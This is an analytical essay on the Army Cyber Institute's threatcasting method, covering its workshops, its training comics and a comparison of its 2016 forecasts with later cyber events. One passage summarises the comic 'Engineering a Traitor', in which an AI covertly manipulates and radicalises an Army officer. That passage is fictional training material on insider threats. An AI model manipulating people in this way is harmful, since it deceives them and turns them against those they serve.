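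This project's research question was how the United States and its Indo-Pacific allies should organise and coordinate their cyber defence to prevail in competition with China. It was more specific than the 2020 WMD project's question of what the threats were. It gives decision-makers something closer to what they need, but it fixes China as the adversary and assumes that coordination is part of the answer before anyone writes a scenario.

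The ACI published the report itself in July 2024, and Johnson is not among its six authors. Brown, the main link with the ASU projects, took part in the 2017 workshop and co-wrote both 2020 reports, the microtargeting report, and this one. The ACI could evidently run the method without Johnson, though it still relied on someone he had trained.

### Turning findings into comics

Vanatta and Johnson found that technical reports did not always hold the attention of senior leaders, who might not have time for a long document but could read and pass on a four-page comic. The Army had also long used comics for instruction. The stories were also a problem, because many of those from Tempe were only indirectly connected to military life.

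The ACI therefore held another workshop. *Threatcasting in a Military Setting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2020) describes how soldiers, Marines and officers of all ranks spent two days applying the threats from the 2016 and 2017 reports to military operations. The results became a series of comics and animated films. In one of these, *11.25.27*, a soldier's tweet about a late shipment sets off a terrorist attack on the Seattle docks through the Army's automated supply chain.

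*Engineering a Traitor* adapts the surveillance and coercion finding. In the story, an AI singles out the main character, Army captain Jake Roberts. It alters his picture of reality, nudges his behaviour and gradually radicalises him until he is a threat to his own side. The Army trains soldiers to spot the warning signs of an insider threat, and Vanatta and Johnson wanted readers to consider how those signs might look different if an AI did the recruiting. The plot goes beyond most of the original finding because Roberts, unlike a blackmail victim, does not know he is being used and so cannot report it.

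Johnson gave a more general reason in an interview with Farsight, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. He called ordinary scenario planning "bloodless" and said a story can show how a technology affects people on the ground. *Quantum Winner*, another comic for the ACI, follows three soldiers in a battle where encryption and GPS fail, and uses the word "quantum" only in the title.

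Vanatta and Johnson's 2018 paper emphasises senior leaders as an audience for the comics, but Colonel Hall, then the ACI's director, also hoped to reach industry, universities and the junior leaders who would have to deal with these threats later. The comics are several steps removed from the original workshop. Participants wrote outlines, analysts combined these into themes, and a second group turned the themes into new military plots. *Engineering a Traitor* leaves readers to work out the defences for themselves, although Johnson says practical action sets threatcasting apart.

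## Has it anticipated threats, and has anyone acted on it?

The 2016 workshop looked ahead to 2026, so its warnings can now be compared with events. In *A Widening Attack Plain*, his report on the workshop, Johnson argued that cyber threats would spread from data to people, then to physical systems, and finally to weapons. Until then, he wrote, most attacks had involved stealing or leaking data. Over the next decade, he expected attackers to target individuals online, take over machinery, and combine hacking with physical violence in "blended" attacks.

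### The picture of 2026

One of the two main threats the report describes is the use of false data as a weapon. Automated systems act on information they often cannot check, so an attacker who corrupts that information can control what the systems do. Johnson gave the example of hackers who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and posted that a bombing at the White House had injured President Obama. The US stock market fell by about 1% in seconds, briefly losing $136 billion.

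The other threat is that "efficiency is easy to hack". If attackers know what a system is designed to maximise, they can steer it without breaking it. In the refrigerator story, set in autumn 2025, terrorists backed by an invented country, Kraznovia, learn that the radiation scanners at New York's port tend to fail in near-freezing temperatures. Posing as reporters, they pay a port worker to tell them about the next failure. They also use a small New Jersey business with weak security to see the region's deliveries.

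When two of the port's three scanners break down, the terrorists rent a botnet of millions of hijacked smart refrigerators, which order dairy at premium rates. The delivery software maximises profit, so it sends trucks for the dairy orders and leaves the spare detectors in a Pennsylvania warehouse. The port resorts to random manual checks, which gives the terrorists a 90% chance of getting a dirty bomb through. The bomb explodes too early to hit the crowded city centre, but it kills many people near the port.

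This illustrates the point about efficiency well. A fairly obvious remedy is a rule that parts for radiation scanners always ship first, but the report's main list of actions doesn't include such a rule. Most of the actions are much broader, such as a national centre where members of the public could report cyber threats, international standards for human control of automation, and an AI fact-checker that scores how likely a piece of information is to be true. Johnson concedes that the Army cannot defend most of these areas itself and would have to persuade others to act.

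The participants also set milestones. By 2020 they wanted:

- a worldwide framework for sharing threat reports, national cyber drills, and a pilot study of "cyber citizenship"
- encryption standards for connected devices
- a measure of how much human backup an automated system has, with minimum levels for critical systems.

By 2024, they wanted to see security standards put into practice by trade associations, cyber drills in the largest cities, a government-approved digital identity, and a single stream of data shared by all government agencies.

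The flags include robots that kill without a human decision, tracking devices that nobody can avoid, a "Cyber 9-11", a fatal hack of an automated vehicle, a global recession, and the United States leaving NATO.

### The warnings and the events

The weakness behind the story was real, although nobody has set off a dirty bomb in New York or used refrigerators to buy up its milk. In October 2016, about two months after the workshop, attackers used Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras and other household devices, to make Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for parts of a day. In June 2025, the FBI warned about BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of home devices such as TV streaming boxes.

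Other details were too ambitious. Self-driving trucks are commonplace in the story, but in the real 2025 they were only starting commercial runs in Texas. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also reported in 2025 that phishing, an old technique, was still the main way into a network (quoted in Vu, 2026, *Future-Back Threat Modeling*).

The table compares six of the report's flags with events.

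| Flag | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hack around an election makes people question its legitimacy | Russian hackers stole Democratic Party emails, which WikiLeaks published in July 2016 | Occurred, but had begun before the workshop |
| The United States reverses its net neutrality policy | Regulators repealed the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024; a court struck them down in January 2025 | Occurred |
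| The United States cancels the NAFTA and TPP trade agreements | It left the TPP in 2017 and replaced NAFTA with a similar agreement in 2020 | Partly occurred |
| Attackers hack Amazon's supply chain | A June 2025 attack on United Natural Foods, the main distributor for Amazon's Whole Foods, left shelves empty | Partly occurred |
| The European Union's privacy laws are abolished | Stricter rules took effect in 2018, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of them | Not occurred |
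| Attackers use a harmless product for harmful purposes | Mirai would count, but so would many attacks before 2016 | Too vague to judge |

Several of the flags were easy to foresee, which makes these results less impressive than they look. Both main candidates in the 2016 presidential election opposed the TPP. One group listed the date of that election, 8 November 2016, as a flag, and according to the workshop notes, another group thought the flags had already happened. The final report also cites news coverage of Russian hacking from December 2016, four months after the workshop.

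Flags are supposed to be hard or impossible to reverse, but regulators reversed the net neutrality flag seven years later, and a court then overturned their decision. A flag can also come true for reasons unrelated to the threat. The global recession arrived in 2020 because of a pandemic, so it was weak evidence of whether a cyber attack was getting closer.

The deadline for Group 1214's flags, from the story about Gill's AI, is 2027. Strong economic incentives to develop AI have certainly appeared, so the first flag has occurred, at least loosely. Another flag is private companies driving national policy. Companies now have some of the powers it described. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, for instance, have carried Ukrainian military communications since 2022. Whether companies "drive" policy is a matter of opinion, so this flag has partly occurred at most. The last flag, about the host country's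 weaknesses, is too vague to judge.

### What the comparison can show

A comparison like this can show whether the participants noticed real weaknesses and trends, but not how accurate the method is, because they gave no probabilities. If they had given the refrigerator attack a 1% chance, its absence would be unsurprising, but if they had said 80%, its absence would be strong evidence that they had misjudged the risk.

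Threatcasting is harder to evaluate when its goal is prevention. CBS News reported that the Army had written the story to stop such attacks from happening. If so, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the work succeeded, since the attack may have been prevented or may never have been likely. Showing that it did succeed would require evidence that defenders took an action because of the workshop and that the action stopped something. It would also help to compare the workshop's flags with a list from people who had not used the method, to see whether those people did any worse.

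Vanatta and Johnson have a partial answer. They argue that users can check a scenario over time by asking whether its earliest flag appeared on schedule and whether any proposed action defenders took had the intended effect. This is sensible, but it requires dates. The 2016 report sets its milestones at four and eight years but does not date its flags, so a reader in 2020 could not have said which flags were late.

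They also proposed an automated tool that would search the internet for signs of the flags and update the scenarios. The tool apparently did not exist two years later, when the reports on information warfare and weapons of mass destruction both described flag monitoring as an unsolved problem.

A second proposal came from Nolan Hedglin, a West Point cadet who wrote his 2018 honours thesis on simulating threatcasting scenarios. He planned to build an agent-based model of the refrigerator story, a computer simulation in which the users, attackers, defenders and technology would each follow their own rules of behaviour and interact. He would then use it to test possible defences. Vanatta and Johnson say that "work was started" on a proof of concept, but no results are known. Even a finished simulation would have shown only which defences worked under its assumptions, not how likely the attack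 was.

Vanatta and Johnson say that threatcasting is not a crystal ball, but they also suggest that, with only the information available in 1935, it could have come closer than most methods to predicting Hiroshima. They offer no test of this, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one now, since everyone already knows about the atomic bomb.

### How a scored study works

Long-range military forecasts can be tested if they are specific enough. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements about the technology that would exist by 2020 from five authors or projects of the 1990s, including a thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements, and at least four assessed each one.

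A forecast counted as true if the technology had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles.

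These figures probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. They acknowledge that such a miss could lead to a catastrophic surprise, which the ACI is supposed to prevent. They were also the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-term research can be planned. However, they scored the forecasts about two years early, so some technologies still had time to appear.

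Threatcasting would be harder to score. Judges could decide whether a robot that kills without human approval exists, but many of the 2016 flags would be too vague to judge. An attack also depends on somebody choosing to carry it out. Kott and Perconti deliberately avoided that difficulty by asking whether a technology was ready, not whether anyone had used it in a war. Still, their study shows that forecasts made ten years ahead can be scored, and that even a novel can contain forecasts clear enough to judge.

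### Evidence of use

The best-documented use of threatcasting outside the Army was at Cisco, the networking company. Its innovation programme, Hyperinnovation Living Labs, asked Johnson to develop the refrigerator story into a comic, *Two Days After Tuesday*. West Point's repository dates the comic to 2018 and Brown dates it to 2016, but the work probably took place in 2017, when Vanatta and Johnson say Cisco used the method.

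The comic introduced a two-day session on securing digital supply chains. Senior executives from Cisco, Citibank, General Electric, Intel and the logistics company DB Schenker were to take ideas through 12 rounds of user feedback and build increasingly robust prototypes. Symbols in the artwork pointed to five business opportunities, including certifying that goods are safe and protecting designs for 3D printing. Kate O'Keeffe, who ran the programme, said people find it hard to imagine even five years ahead, and that immersing them in a future scenario makes clear what solutions they need.

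This is good evidence that a company found the story useful for starting a discussion, but weaker evidence that anything came of it. Brown says the comic informed the executives' planning, but he cites the comic itself, in which Johnson describes what the executives "will" do and ends by telling readers to stay tuned. In their 2020 chapter on military uses, Vanatta and Johnson go further and say that Cisco applied the method "with specific results". The comic cannot support that claim, since Johnson wrote it before the session.

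There is even less evidence that the Army has acted on the reports. Brown reports that it used the later comics to train and educate its workforce, but he names no Army decision that came from a report. He says that further planning based on the scenarios remains "behind the secret walls of military installations". That may well be true, and as an Army officer he would be in a good position to know, but it should not count for much because readers cannot check it.

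Brown also points to the Threatcasting Lab's continuing relationships with the ACI, the FBI and the Secret Service. These relationships suggest that the sponsors were satisfied, but the sponsors may have valued the discussion or the contacts regardless of how good the warnings were.

Even an action that matches a milestone may have another cause. The ACI ran cyber exercises with cities, called Jack Voltaic, including one in Houston in 2018. But the series began in New York in August 2016, the same month as the workshop, so the report cannot have inspired it. In December 2020, close to the four-year milestone, Congress set security requirements for connected devices bought by the federal government, but by then Mirai had given Congress a much more prominent reason to act than the report.

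### Brown's tests of the method

Brown's dissertation is the most detailed examination of threatcasting, but he started by assuming that the method works instead of investigating whether it does. He defines a successful project as one whose recommendations are feasible and meet the aims set at the start, so a project can count as successful even if its threats were never likely.

In his main experiment, on how analysts think, Brown gave four experienced threatcasting analysts the same three scenarios, adapted from an unpublished workshop on public health after the pandemic. They recorded themselves thinking aloud as they looked for themes and surprises, and he then interviewed each of them for about an hour. He found common habits as well as individual differences. But Johnson had trained all four, so the common habits may reflect his teaching rather than the material, as Brown expected.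 A test with analysts from outside the group would have been much stronger.

Brown also says there is no way to test whether one technique for labelling the stories brings an analyst closer to a novel finding than another. This makes it odd that he says his own techniques will "do nothing but improve" the analyst's craft. He suspects that different participants would produce different futures, but measuring the difference would require several controlled experiments in which separate groups studied the same topic. He leaves these experiments for future research.

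Brown's most damaging observation is that participants become so absorbed in inventing the threat that they neglect the solutions during backcasting. He suggests holding a separate event for backcasting, or asking for actions that the client itself can take. The problem matters because Johnson and Vanatta present specific actions as threatcasting's main advantage over scenario planning. It would also help explain why the 2016 participants worked out an elaborate attack on a port and then recommended a "community bulletin board for cyber".

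The outside objections, from Chase Cunningham and the WMD Center, were narrower, and neither evaluated the method as a whole.

### Two other approaches

Vu's Future-Back Threat Modeling, first described in 2025, is meant to connect imagined futures to the technical work of security teams. An organisation starts with a serious loss it might suffer, works backwards to the assumptions that make it feel safe today, and tests them. A delivery company in the refrigerator story, for example, might identify its assumption that orders from appliances reflect what customers want, then send a flood of false orders through a test system.

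Vu also uses the words "flags" and "gates", but his gates are reviews in which managers consider the evidence and decide what to do, rather than actions against the threat. These reviews can lead to specific safeguards. His flags are easier to monitor than most of Johnson's. His flags for an attack through software suppliers, for example, include code from unknown contributors and a sudden rise in unchecked components.

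In his one worked example, Vu put a fake management page for a security product online and recorded attempts to break into it in November 2025. The attempts matched a known attack, but he could not tell whether someone had targeted his system or automated programs were scanning the whole internet. Other researchers had already reported the attack, so he was testing a present danger rather than a forecast. Vu says that the example does not validate the method and that the method needs long-term comparative studies.

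The Army's recent tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talk through a hypothetical crisis, are more closely tied to decisions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Army leaders at the Pentagon for half a day on 27 April 2026, with the ACI as a partner. In the scenario, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond.

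The organisers wrote the scenario in advance and asked the executives for tools that already existed. The Army planned to try out promising ones within 30 to 90 days. Its first exercise, in September 2025, had launched Project ARIA, a programme to bring AI to front-line units, budgeting and supply chains. This links an exercise to a decision more clearly than anything Brown or Johnson reports for threatcasting, but the account is the Army's own, and the launch doesn't show that the programme works.

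The presence of senior people probably explains much of the difference. The Secretary of the Army opened the April exercise, and the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to work on. A threatcasting workshop could invite people with the same authority. The short deadline would be harder to copy, because a company can offer a product for a problem the Army has now but may have nothing to sell for one ten years away.
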